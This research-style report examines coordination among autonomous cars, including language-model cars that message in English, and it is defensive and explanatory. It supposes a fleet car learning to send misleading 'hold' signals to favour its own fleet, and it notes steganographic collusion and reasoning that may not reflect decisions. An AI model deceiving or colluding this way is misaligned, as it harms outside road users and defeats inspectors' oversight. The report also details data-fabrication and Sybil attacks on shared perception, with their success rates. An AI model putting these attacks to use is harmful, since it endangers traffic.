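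The small model was too cautious when there was no danger. In a safe version of the first overtaking scenario, it never crashed but passed the truck only 14.4% of the time. On a real road, the drivers behind it would be stuck too, but the experiment counts this only as a failure for the car and doesn't measure their delay.

### What an inspector can check

Cars can also learn to communicate in numbers. *CoopReflect* compares its system with Coopernaut, an earlier one whose cars exchange numerical summaries that a neural network computes from laser-scanner data. Coopernaut succeeded 80.7% to 90.5% of the time in the three hidden-danger scenarios. This is a little below CoopReflect's results, but Coopernaut had to interpret sensor data, while the language models received accurate descriptions of the scene. Only cars trained to use the same code can decode Coopernaut's messages, and human drivers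 can't read them.

| What an inspector wants to know | English messages | Learned numerical codes |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the message, and when | Recorded in the log | Recorded in the log |
| Whether the message is true | Compare it with sensor records | Work out what the numbers represent first |
| Whether the sender did what it announced | Compare it with the car's movements | Work out what the numbers represent first |
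| Whether the message affected the receiver | Change the message and rerun the scene | Change the numbers and rerun the scene |
| Why the sender acted | The message alone can't establish this | The message alone can't establish this |

Because the language models' notes are in plain English, an inspector can find problems in a learned strategy by reading it. In the left-turn scenario, the turning car has to give way to oncoming traffic, but the learned strategy that Cui and colleagues print in their appendix has the parked truck instruct the oncoming car to yield. The turning car waits if the oncoming car doesn't acknowledge this, so the plan is not reckless, but it still tries to shift the delay to the driver who has priority. For the highway merge, the notes say that the vehicle behind the one opening the gap should keep its speed or slow slightly, although that vehicle may not be part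 of the conversation. If the same strategies existed only as numbers inside a neural network, the inspector would have to discover both problems from the cars' behaviour.

Readable messages can still be misleading. One of the simpler learning methods produced messages that didn't always match what the cars did. The debriefed cars struggled to understand long messages, so they came to rely on short signals such as "hold" and "go". These are English words, but their exact meaning depends on what the group has learned to do when it receives them. Another possibility is steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text, which Hammond and colleagues list among the forms of AI collusion.

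A message can be true and match the sender's actions without revealing the reason for them. Suppose a fleet car tells another company's car to hold because a cyclist is ahead. The cyclist is there, and the sender slows down as announced. But the sender may have learned to send "hold" whenever this lets another car from its own fleet go first, and the cyclist may just be a convenient explanation. An inspector could rerun the scene without the cyclist, then with the cyclist but without that second fleet car. If "hold" disappears only in the second rerun, the cyclist was not the reason for the message.

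An inspector might learn more from the reasoning that the large models write before each command. But the models are rewarded for arriving and not crashing, regardless of whether that reasoning accurately describes how they reached their decisions. The small model, which is the version fast enough for the road, writes no reasoning, so an inspector has less to examine.

Cui and colleagues assume that the cars intend to tell the truth and do what they announce. This is reasonable within a group that shares one reward, because misleading a partner usually lowers the total, but it is less reasonable when the receiver is an outsider whose delay does not reduce the group's reward.

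### When conventions clash

All these cars trained with the partners they later met on the road. A car from another company might interpret "hold" differently, or might wait for the other car to open the gap. Cui and colleagues leave encounters between cars with different conventions to future work.

Hammond and colleagues tested whether two language models that had learned opposite rules about which way to pull over would block an ambulance. The researchers used GPT-4 to write questions and answers about two countries' driving rules, checked them by hand, and trained a separate copy of GPT-3.5 on each country's set. In the test, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A third model described the scene to both driving models, and each chose a move, such as changing to the right lane. A run counted as a failure if the moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

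The trained models failed in 31 of 40 runs, whereas two drivers who each chose a side by coin toss would block the road in about 20. The models did worse than chance because each car reliably followed a learned rule for choosing a side, and the two rules conflicted.

The untrained models, which failed in two runs, are a limited comparison because they had neither the trained pair's special training nor its conflicting rules. A better comparison would use two models trained on the same country's rules. If they cleared the road, the conflicting rules would be the cause of the original pair's failures. If they also failed often, the training itself might have made the models worse drivers.

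Real cars would presumably follow the law of the country they are in, so this clash is unlikely. Unwritten habits, such as how long to wait at a four-way stop, are a more plausible source of trouble. Two companies that train their cars separately could arrive at different habits, each of which works well within its own fleet.

In the ambulance case, one car could prevent the failure by announcing that it was moving right, so that the other could do the same. Hammond and colleagues point out that this works when everyone wants the same result, because no one has a reason to lie or to ignore the message. They add that it may not work when decisions take a fraction of a second, or when systems don't recognise that they need to coordinate. The cars must also interpret the message the same way.

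Merging is harder because the cars' interests differ. Avoiding a crash benefits both, but each does better if the other slows down. A car may send the message "I can't slow down" because it is true, or because it has learned that the message makes other cars give way.

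## False reports in shared perception

A car that receives the message "I can't slow down" can watch what the sender does next, but a message about a place the car can't see is harder to check. Cooperative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data or the objects they have detected, is meant to cover such places, like the road behind a parked lorry. One false contribution can make the receiving car detect a vehicle that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The evidence on how often false contributions succeed, and how often defences catch them, comes from simulation and from a few real cars on a test site.

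### How cars combine what they sense

Most of this research uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) distinguishes three ways for cars to combine their data. In early fusion, they exchange the raw points, and the receiving car merges the clouds before detecting objects. In intermediate fusion, each car's neural network first condenses its points into a feature map, a grid of numbers describing each patch of road, and the receiver merges the grids. In late fusion, each car detects objects itself and sends only a list of them, which takes less bandwidth but makes the combined result less certain.

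When a car merges points or grids, its software gives each possible object a confidence score and keeps those that score above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and honest data give a hidden cyclist a score of 0.6. False data about the same patch of road might lower the score to 0.3, and the software would then drop the cyclist even though an honest car sensed her. When cars share lists of objects instead, a dishonest car can add an object but can't delete an entry that an honest car sent.

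### An experiment with one lying car

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested how much damage one participating car could do. The study assumed that an attacker controls the car's hardware and software and can send any data. It simulated 300 scenes in which the attacker tried to make another connected car, the victim, detect a car that didn't exist, and 300 in which it tried to hide a real one. Each scene had three to five connected cars, and the target was within 30 metres of the victim.

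"On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception" proposes a countermeasure called collaborative anomaly detection (CAD). Each car divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and broadcasts this map. Cars that receive it check for contradictions, such as a detected object in an area that another car sees as free, or an occupied area where the merged data show no object. The whole check takes 92 milliseconds, just within one lidar cycle.

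| What the cars share | Attacker's goal | Attack succeeds | CAD detects the attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | Add a car | 86.0% | 83.8% | 2.0% |
| Raw points | Hide a car | 87.3% | 81.2% | 5.6% |
| Feature maps | Add a car | 90.0% | 83.4% | 2.0% |
| Feature maps | Hide a car | 99.3% | 83.6% | 2.2% |
| Object lists | Add a car | 98.7% | 80.8% | 2.7% |
| Object lists | Hide a car | 0.3% | – | – |

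The paper's summary gives a higher detection rate, 91.5% with 3% false alarms. Dividing the detections in the first four rows by the number of successful attacks gives 91.6%, so the summary's figure probably excludes failed attacks. The definition of a successful attack also favors the attacker, because a fake car counts if the victim detects anything overlapping the chosen spot.

Pedestrians are harder to protect than cars. They are small, so slight errors in the maps look like contradictions, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%.

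Zhang and colleagues also recorded eight scenarios with three lidar-equipped cars at Mcity, a mock town in Michigan, and used the recordings to test the attacks on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In one scenario, the victim was turning right on green and the attacker made a fake car appear to cross its path. Apollo stopped to give way. In another, the attacker hid an approaching car as the victim pulled out of a parking space, and Apollo reported a collision. CAD raised an alarm 2.1 seconds before the collision.

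The researchers wrote these attacks, and no car learned to send false reports. But the right turn shows how a group of cars could benefit from them. A group that can make other cars stop can go first, much as the colluders in Monaco did by misreporting their numbers to the signal.

### Certificates and revocation

The attacker's car would have passed every certificate check because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it alters the data before the security software signs it. Certificates do let an authority exclude the car afterwards. ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport systems, distinguishes two kinds of credential. A long-term enrolment credential proves that a device is legitimate, and the device uses it to request the short-lived pseudonym certificates with which it signs messages.

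ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) describes two kinds of list for excluding a device. A revocation list goes to other cars, which then ignore the device's messages. A denylist goes only to certificate issuers, so the device gets no new certificates but can use its existing ones until they expire.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that a car can enter and leave the radio range of a compromised vehicle before learning that the vehicle's certificate has been revoked. If the range is 300 metres and two cars approach each other at 25 metres per second each, they can exchange messages for only 12 seconds. The paper suggests shorter certificate lifetimes, faster distribution of revocations, or roadside units that broadcast current blocklists. *CATS* (2025) describes a scheme in which certificates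 work only while the car keeps receiving short activation codes. An authority can then exclude a car without a blocklist by withholding the next code.

These measures do not detect lies, and they each work on one device at a time. If three colluding cars take turns lying, each attracts only a third of the suspicion, and the group can continue after losing one car.

### One car posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one device poses as several vehicles. Cars change certificates to protect privacy, so each needs a supply of them, which makes the attack easier. The Australian agency TCA (2020) quotes a projection that the full American system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles, or roughly 20 a week for each. If all 20 were valid at once, one car could sign messages as 20 different vehicles.

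*Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) assumes an attacker who invents vehicles and has valid pseudonym certificates that pass normal authentication. In one variant of the attack, the invented vehicles simulate a traffic jam to mislead the planning software of nearby cars.

One defence is to limit how many certificates a car can use at once. Another is to check whether each claimed vehicle has a believable history. In *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, each car signs its own path with a private key and roadside units verify the signature, so a dishonest car can't claim a real car's path as its own. Checks on movement also keep working when a car changes certificates. However, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* warns that phantom vehicles with plausible paths could evade these checks for a while.

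A Sybil check, which looks for phantom vehicles, does not detect collusion among real cars. Three colluding cars with their own certificates and genuine paths would pass even a perfect check. The check still matters because it forces attackers who want a majority to use real cars, which are much more expensive than certificates.

### Checks against physics and the car's own sensors

A receiver can reject some messages from their contents alone. ETSI's examples include a speed too high for the type of vehicle, a change of position that doesn't match the reported speed, and a car driving at open-road speed where the map shows a building.

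Lidar data can be checked in a similar way. Laser pulses shouldn't pass through a solid car, so an object with too much visible free space inside it is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues applied this check, called CARLO, to false point clouds and detected 77.7% of them, with 3.9% false alarms. An attacker who took the check into account reduced detection to 63.8% and raised false alarms to 14.7%. A more careful attacker made the check little better than guessing, and the attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

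Colluding senders can make their false data both physically plausible and consistent with one another. If three cars report the same nonexistent car from three angles, each report may look plausible and all three will match.

A car's own sensors are a better safeguard because false reports from other cars can't outvote them, however many there are. CAD gives the car's own map priority over the others unless it has evidence that someone has tampered with the sensors. The table shows how often CAD found an error using only this map and using every car's map. Most of the rates are lower than those in the earlier table, especially for missing cars, because they include the detector's ordinary mistakes, many of which occur far from the car.

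| What the cars share | Type of error | Own map only | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | Added car | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Raw points | Missing car | 24.0% | 38.0% |
| Feature maps | Added car | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| Feature maps | Missing car | 28.7% | 42.5% |
| Object lists | Added car | 78.1% | 84.8% |

Other cars' maps add 7 to 14 percentage points. This gain includes cases where the car has no view of its own, which are the cases cooperative perception is meant for. In the right-turn scenario, the fake car was in the victim's blind spot, and another honest car exposed it.

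Comparing data from different types of sensor is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues also tested LIFE, a method that matches objects in the car's own camera images with those in the lidar data it receives. It detected about 80% of attacks on shared raw points but gave 26% false alarms, because either sensor can be inaccurate for distant objects.

### Agreement among witnesses

For places a car can't see, it has to rely on other cars as witnesses. Suppose it asks five of them whether a hidden lane is clear and believes the majority. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three err:

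10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

If five witnesses are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If all five always make the same error, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Deliberate false reports do more damage than errors that vehicles share. If three of five reporting vehicles collude, they can make the majority wrong at any time. Smaller groups also do a lot of harm, because honest vehicles sometimes make errors that turn the false reports into a majority.

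| Liars among the five | Chance of a wrong majority when they lie |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 100% |

Agreement among cars adds evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Five honest cars from one fleet can still make the same mistake because they run the same perception software. For example, all five may miss an unusual trailer that the software fails to recognise, although they won't always fail together because they see it from different angles. Suppose each car is wrong 10% of the time and half of its errors are shared by the whole fleet. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding a hundred more cars from the same fleet can't bring this below 5%, but adding a few from another company might.

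CAD builds its maps by grouping lidar points geometrically, without the neural network that detects objects, so the two methods tend to make different mistakes. A single honest car that sees the disputed spot can also raise an alarm without a majority, which may be why adding a second attacker reduced the detection rate by only about 5%.

CAD may not be able to identify which cars are lying. Zhang and colleagues say that a majority vote could identify the attacker, but not reliably when honest cars are in the minority. With three colluders and two honest cars, CAD would still raise an alarm, but a majority vote would wrongly identify the honest cars as the attackers. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to control every car around a victim on a busy road. That is reasonable for an attacker who has to take over cars one at a time, but a robotaxi operator may already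 have several cars on the same street, and one faulty or malicious software update could affect them all.

### Defences against several liars

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, propose a defence that doesn't depend on an honest majority. One attacker controls any number of the cars short of all of them, and may also have corrupted the receiver's own sensor data. Instead of counting votes, the receiver compares the present with the recent past, because traffic changes very little in a tenth of a second. To compare two successive frames, or lidar snapshots, the researchers calculate

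overlap = *M* / (*a* + *b* − *M*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of objects in the two frames and *M* is the number that match. The overlap averaged about 0.8 with honest data and was rarely above 0.3 under attack.

For each new frame, the receiver splits the cars into two groups, merges each group's data separately, and compares both results with the last frame it trusted. A group should pass only if all its members are honest. If the receiver splits the cars at random and *k* of them lie, a group passes with a probability of about 1/2ᵏ, so the share of passes reveals the number of liars:

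*k* ≈ log₂(1 / share of passes)

In a test with five cars, two of them malicious, 25.8% of groups passed, which gives an estimate of 1.95 malicious cars. The cars that almost never belong to a passing group are likely the malicious ones. The full method saves time by grouping the current suspects together. It needed 2.5 checks per frame on average and restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack.

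This improves on voting because it can work with four liars among five cars. But it assumes that the first frame is correct and that every car uses the same perception model. Identifying the liars also takes time. With random splits, the share of passes took 21 to 40 frames to settle, or about two to four seconds at ten frames per second.

A small, consistent false report might also get past this check. Suppose two successive frames each contain 20 objects and 18 of them match, an overlap of 18/22, or 0.82. Adding one fake car to the second frame lowers the overlap only to 18/23, or 0.78, which is close to the average for honest reports. The attackers in Yu and colleagues' experiment tried to cause as much error as possible across the whole scene, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker changed one spot and left the rest nearly untouched. Three cars that agreed to report the same fake car,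 and made it move smoothly, would be more like Zhang and colleagues' attacker.

*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that subtle changes can evade defences that look for outliers at a single moment, and adds a check on how objects have moved. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that plans its false data over a sequence of moments and evades anomaly detection. The paper proposes checking individual objects, which detects local changes better. *CP-Guard+* (2025) tries to recognise malicious senders from their feature maps, before the receiver uses those maps to detect objects. This saves computation, but Yu and colleagues say that detectors trained to tell genuine data from malicious data do worse when several vehicles send false data.

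### Reporting a liar

A car that detects a false message can ignore it, but other cars will still be exposed unless someone investigates the sender. ETSI's standard specifies how a car reports its suspicion to a misbehaviour authority, a process that isn't meant to provide immediate protection. The car chooses whether to report and encloses the suspicious messages with their certificates. It then signs and encrypts the report and sends it when it has a connection.

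A report can rest on five kinds of observation:

- The message contains implausible values.
- It conflicts with earlier messages of the same type from the same sender.
- It conflicts with a map or other local knowledge.
- It conflicts with the reporting car's own sensors.
- It conflicts with a different type of message from the same sender, or with messages from other senders.

The American counterpart, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024), also specifies a general report format and the contents for particular kinds of misbehaviour. ETSI's standard incorporates SAE's format for reports about Basic Safety Messages. It also has formats for reports about ETSI's own status broadcasts and hazard warnings, and for observations that belong to no particular application. It lists no format for reports about the shared object messages of cooperative perception, which carry the lies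 described above.

Enclosing the signed messages in a report prevents colluders from claiming that an honest car sent a message it didn't. But if three cars have signed "the lane is clear" and one has signed "a car is in the lane", the messages show only that at least one car is wrong. If the three are colluding, they can report the honest car and support one another's reports. Sensor readings might help, but they come from the disputing cars.

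False alarms also make individual reports weak evidence. Suppose one in 1,000 objects that cars check is a deliberate fake, and the check flags 90% of fakes and 3% of real objects. For every 1,000 objects, it raises about one true alarm and 30 false ones. An authority that punished every sender after one report would mostly punish innocent people, so it has to wait for repeated reports about the same sender.

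Once the authority has decided who is at fault, it can order a software update, stop issuing certificates to the device, or revoke the ones the device already has. 5GAA adds that doing nothing can be the right response if cars easily filter out the false messages themselves. In its 2024 white paper on misbehaviour detection, 5GAA warned that the systems then being deployed had no rules for choosing among these remedies, which could lead to unfair outcomes. The paper covers only direct broadcasts, not misconduct that passes through an operator's servers.

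The policies for V2X certificates and misbehaviour reporting are also incomplete. According to 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), the United States and Canada had no common certificate policy for direct V2X messages. ETSI notes that the European policy leaves the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release.

### Privacy and repeat offenders

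The authority can see a pattern in the reports only if it knows which ones concern the same car, and pseudonym certificates are designed to hide this. ETSI requires that the authority be unable to link the short-term and long-term identities of either the reported car or the reporting car. A car that sends false data under a new certificate each day can therefore look like a series of different cars, each reported for the first time.

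The usual compromise divides the knowledge between organisations. In ETSI's example of a full system, investigators can ask other parts to link pseudonyms. An authority could then learn that five reports concern one car without learning who owns it. This protects drivers only if the organisations don't pool their records. The approach works best when many reports concern the same car.

A colluding group is harder to find than a single car sending false reports. When three cars confirm one another's false reports, two of them may appear in the record only as witnesses. Collusion shows when the same three cars' reports repeatedly agree with one another and disagree with everyone else's. But if each car uses 20 certificates a week, the three can appear under 8,000 different combinations of certificates. To recognise the group, the authority would have to link the certificates of witnesses as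 well as suspects, which means tracking the movements of many people who have not been accused.

The case for hiding identity is weaker for robotaxis than for private cars, because tracking a company's vehicle doesn't reveal where its owner lives or works, although it could still reveal a passenger's journey. Robotaxis could use certificates that change as often as any other vehicle's but always name the operator. Receivers could then treat matching reports from five cars in one fleet as closer to one independent report than to five, without knowing which cars sent them. However, where an operator has only one or two cars in a district, naming it would make each car easy to follow. It would also let other companies' cars identify the operator.

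## Robotaxi fleets and traffic law

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the groups and wrote the rewards. Robotaxi fleets are existing groups, and they have blocked buses, ambulances and ordinary traffic on public streets. The companies and authorities involved attribute the incidents below to things the cars share, such as software and remote staff, rather than to V2X messages between cars.

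If robotaxis did collude, public records probably wouldn't show it. Federal rules require American operators to report crashes, but a car can delay people without hitting anyone. California also collects data on long stops, but Waymo, which has the most extensive robotaxi service in the state, claims its data is confidential, so San Francisco can't see where Waymo's cars stopped or for how long. Instructions that pass through a company's servers are private too. We can therefore learn a lot about shared faults from the incidents, but very little about whether any fleet favours its own cars.

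### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it should go, and it waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the power cut.

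Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, that its cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

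Robotaxis stalled more than 1,500 times, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. By Waymo's count, the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops. Factors such as congestion or erratic human drivers caused some of them. Waymo told KQED that its crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars.

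*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records some of the harm to outsiders. It lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

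These numbers are probably too low, because city staff had more urgent things to do than file reports. On the other hand, SFMTA admits it's hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, perhaps because cars still had to cross dark junctions on their way back to the depots.

The way a fleet shares its remote staff explains the backlog. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars has staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 1% of the moving cars need help in any given minute, for unrelated reasons. About ten requests arrive, and the number rarely exceeds 20 by chance.

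In a blackout, the cars all have the same problem. If 5% of the moving cars request help each minute, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and the queue grows to 600 cars. The 400 cars still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. A car that joins the queue at that point waits half an hour.

| Situation | Moving cars that ask each minute | Answers per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
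|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1% | 20 | Few | Short |
| Blackout | 5% | 20 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Blackout with twice the staff | 5% | 40 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Blackout with fewer requests | 1.5% | 20 | Few | Short |

In this example, cutting the number of requests helps more than doubling the staff does. Waymo can now reduce requests by marking a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context. It has also set up alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, so it can react sooner. The company told San Francisco's supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

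According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the cars could not have received any remote help if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communications.

Each stalled car followed a cautious rule that works well when only a few cars need help. The rule failed because too many cars followed it at once. The cars were not colluding, because the fleet gained nothing from disrupting the city.

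### Mass stoppages in 2026

On March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), cited a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that calls to the police began at 8:57 p.m. and that nobody was injured. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for hours and that videos online showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

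The Wuhan police blamed a suspected system failure. That could mean a fault in the cars' software, the company's servers or the mobile network, and each would need a different remedy. The San Francisco cars stopped one by one as they reached dark junctions and waited for responses. If a server or network failed in Wuhan, that single failure could have stopped the cars wherever they were.

On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026). Dozens stalled in the gridlock after the show, and several ran out of battery (The Next Web, *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026). Human drivers were also stuck, some until after 1:30 a.m. (KTVU, *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*), so the robotaxis can't have caused all of the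 gridlock.

None of these reports establishes why so many robotaxis were in one place. Central dispatch could cause such crowding by sending each car to where people want rides. Each assignment would look sensible by itself, even if earlier cars had already filled the car park. The dispatch system tracks the location of all its cars, so it could limit how many it sends to one place.

### The school-bus recall

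In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature caused no such problem until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

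The faulty software was in all 3,067 of Waymo's driverless systems. The first known case happened on September 22, and Waymo links the fault to 12 traffic citations from September 25 to November 14. No car hit anyone. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17, before filing the recall report on December 10.

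But Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its system queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

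The remote assistant's mistake affected one car, while the change in prediction software affected all of them. The software fault is also easier to correct, because engineers can install one update everywhere but can't be sure that the next employee will read a video image correctly.

### When every car has the same fault

A fleet's average failure rate, per car or per mile, doesn't show whether its cars fail separately or all at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, about one stalls per day, and a tow truck removes it. If they stall only because of a shared fault that stops the whole fleet one day in 1,000, the average is still one per day, but all 1,000 cars stop together and the city doesn't have enough tow trucks.

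The school-bus fault was different again, because every car had it but it affected a car only when that car met a stopped school bus. The cars passed buses on different days, and no street filled with stalled robotaxis. But every car in the fleet could repeat the same offence until someone noticed the pattern.

One incident can reveal a lot about a fleet whose vehicles share software, whereas we learn little about other drivers when one person drives into a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo encountered a flooded section of road that it couldn't drive through. The recall that followed covered 3,791 systems, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems, presumably including many of the same ones, because they could drive into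 freeway construction zones.

Shared maps and data carry a similar risk. If someone marks an open street as closed, every car in the fleet may avoid it and take the same detour. Waymo's new blackout marker is useful because it reaches the whole fleet, but a mistaken marker would therefore affect every car.

Operators can reasonably reply that shared software also spreads improvements. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault in every car within two weeks of starting the update. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But the benefit depends on noticing the fault early, and the fault had also reached the cars through a software update.

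### Fewer crashes, but blocked ambulances

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the company's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries. The study compared about 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

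Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives crash rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Companies have to report many small incidents that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers judged each crash by its severity. They classed 22% of the 736 crashes with automation engaged, across all companies, as likely to be reported to the police. A stricter or looser judgement would change the result, but only a large change would remove a gap of this size.

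The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The figures don't cover other robotaxi companies, because only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes. If crashes are independent, chance could plausibly have produced anywhere from about 48 to 80, which corresponds to a reduction of between 61% and 76%. That is a solid result for the period studied. But a faulty update could cause a cluster of related crashes that could not be predicted from several years of good data. The study also ends before the power cut and the school-bus fault.

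Blocking an ambulance without touching it doesn't count as a crash. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a pattern of interference with emergency crews. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called these failures a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It also said it would meet with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions.

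The letter was addressed to the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as its obvious target. The company had driverless operations in 11 American cities by then. NHTSA gave no count of incidents and no comparison with human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances, so it isn't possible to weigh the harm from obstruction against the benefit of fewer crashes. A city could have both fewer injuries on ordinary days and slower ambulances during a disaster.

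### Who answers when no one drives

Traffic law normally punishes the driver. California long had no good way to deal with moving violations by a car without one, as a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acknowledged to the Miami Herald. A 2024 law, AB 1777, addresses this gap. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who observes an alleged violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

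The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Losing a permit would hurt a robotaxi company far more than a ticket, but a regulator will hesitate to suspend a whole service over a few illegal turns.

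AB 1777 also requires operators to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human within 30 seconds. During the power cut, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's line.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person in the car who could take over, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for most offences that arise from the automated driving. Robotaxis have no such person, so the Act also provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys. Regulators can order a company to change its vehicles' behaviour, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

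Texas took a simpler route with a 2017 law that made the owner of the automated driving system the operator when compliance with traffic law is judged. In the Austin school-bus case, that points to Waymo, even though a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and the company can't avoid responsibility by blaming the assistant or the software.

### Lawful cars that block a road

All three approaches hold someone responsible when a car breaks a rule, but they work less well when cars block the road as a group even though each one obeys the rules.

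On a street with one lane in each direction, where vehicles may stop for a minute to let passengers out, a single robotaxi can delay the driver behind it by up to a minute. If 30 robotaxis stop one after another, they can block the lane for half an hour. A police officer watching would have no violation to record, because no car stopped for longer than a minute.

In California, the officer therefore couldn't issue a notice. The DMV still controls the permit, but according to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), it decides whether to grant one by assessing whether the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Delaying commuters probably doesn't pose such a risk, although blocking ambulances might. Texas law holds the owner responsible for offences, but there is no offence here. Under the British Act, the test is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely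 and legally, which each of these cars can. It would be better to deal with the problem through conditions on the operator's licence, because they can apply to the whole fleet.

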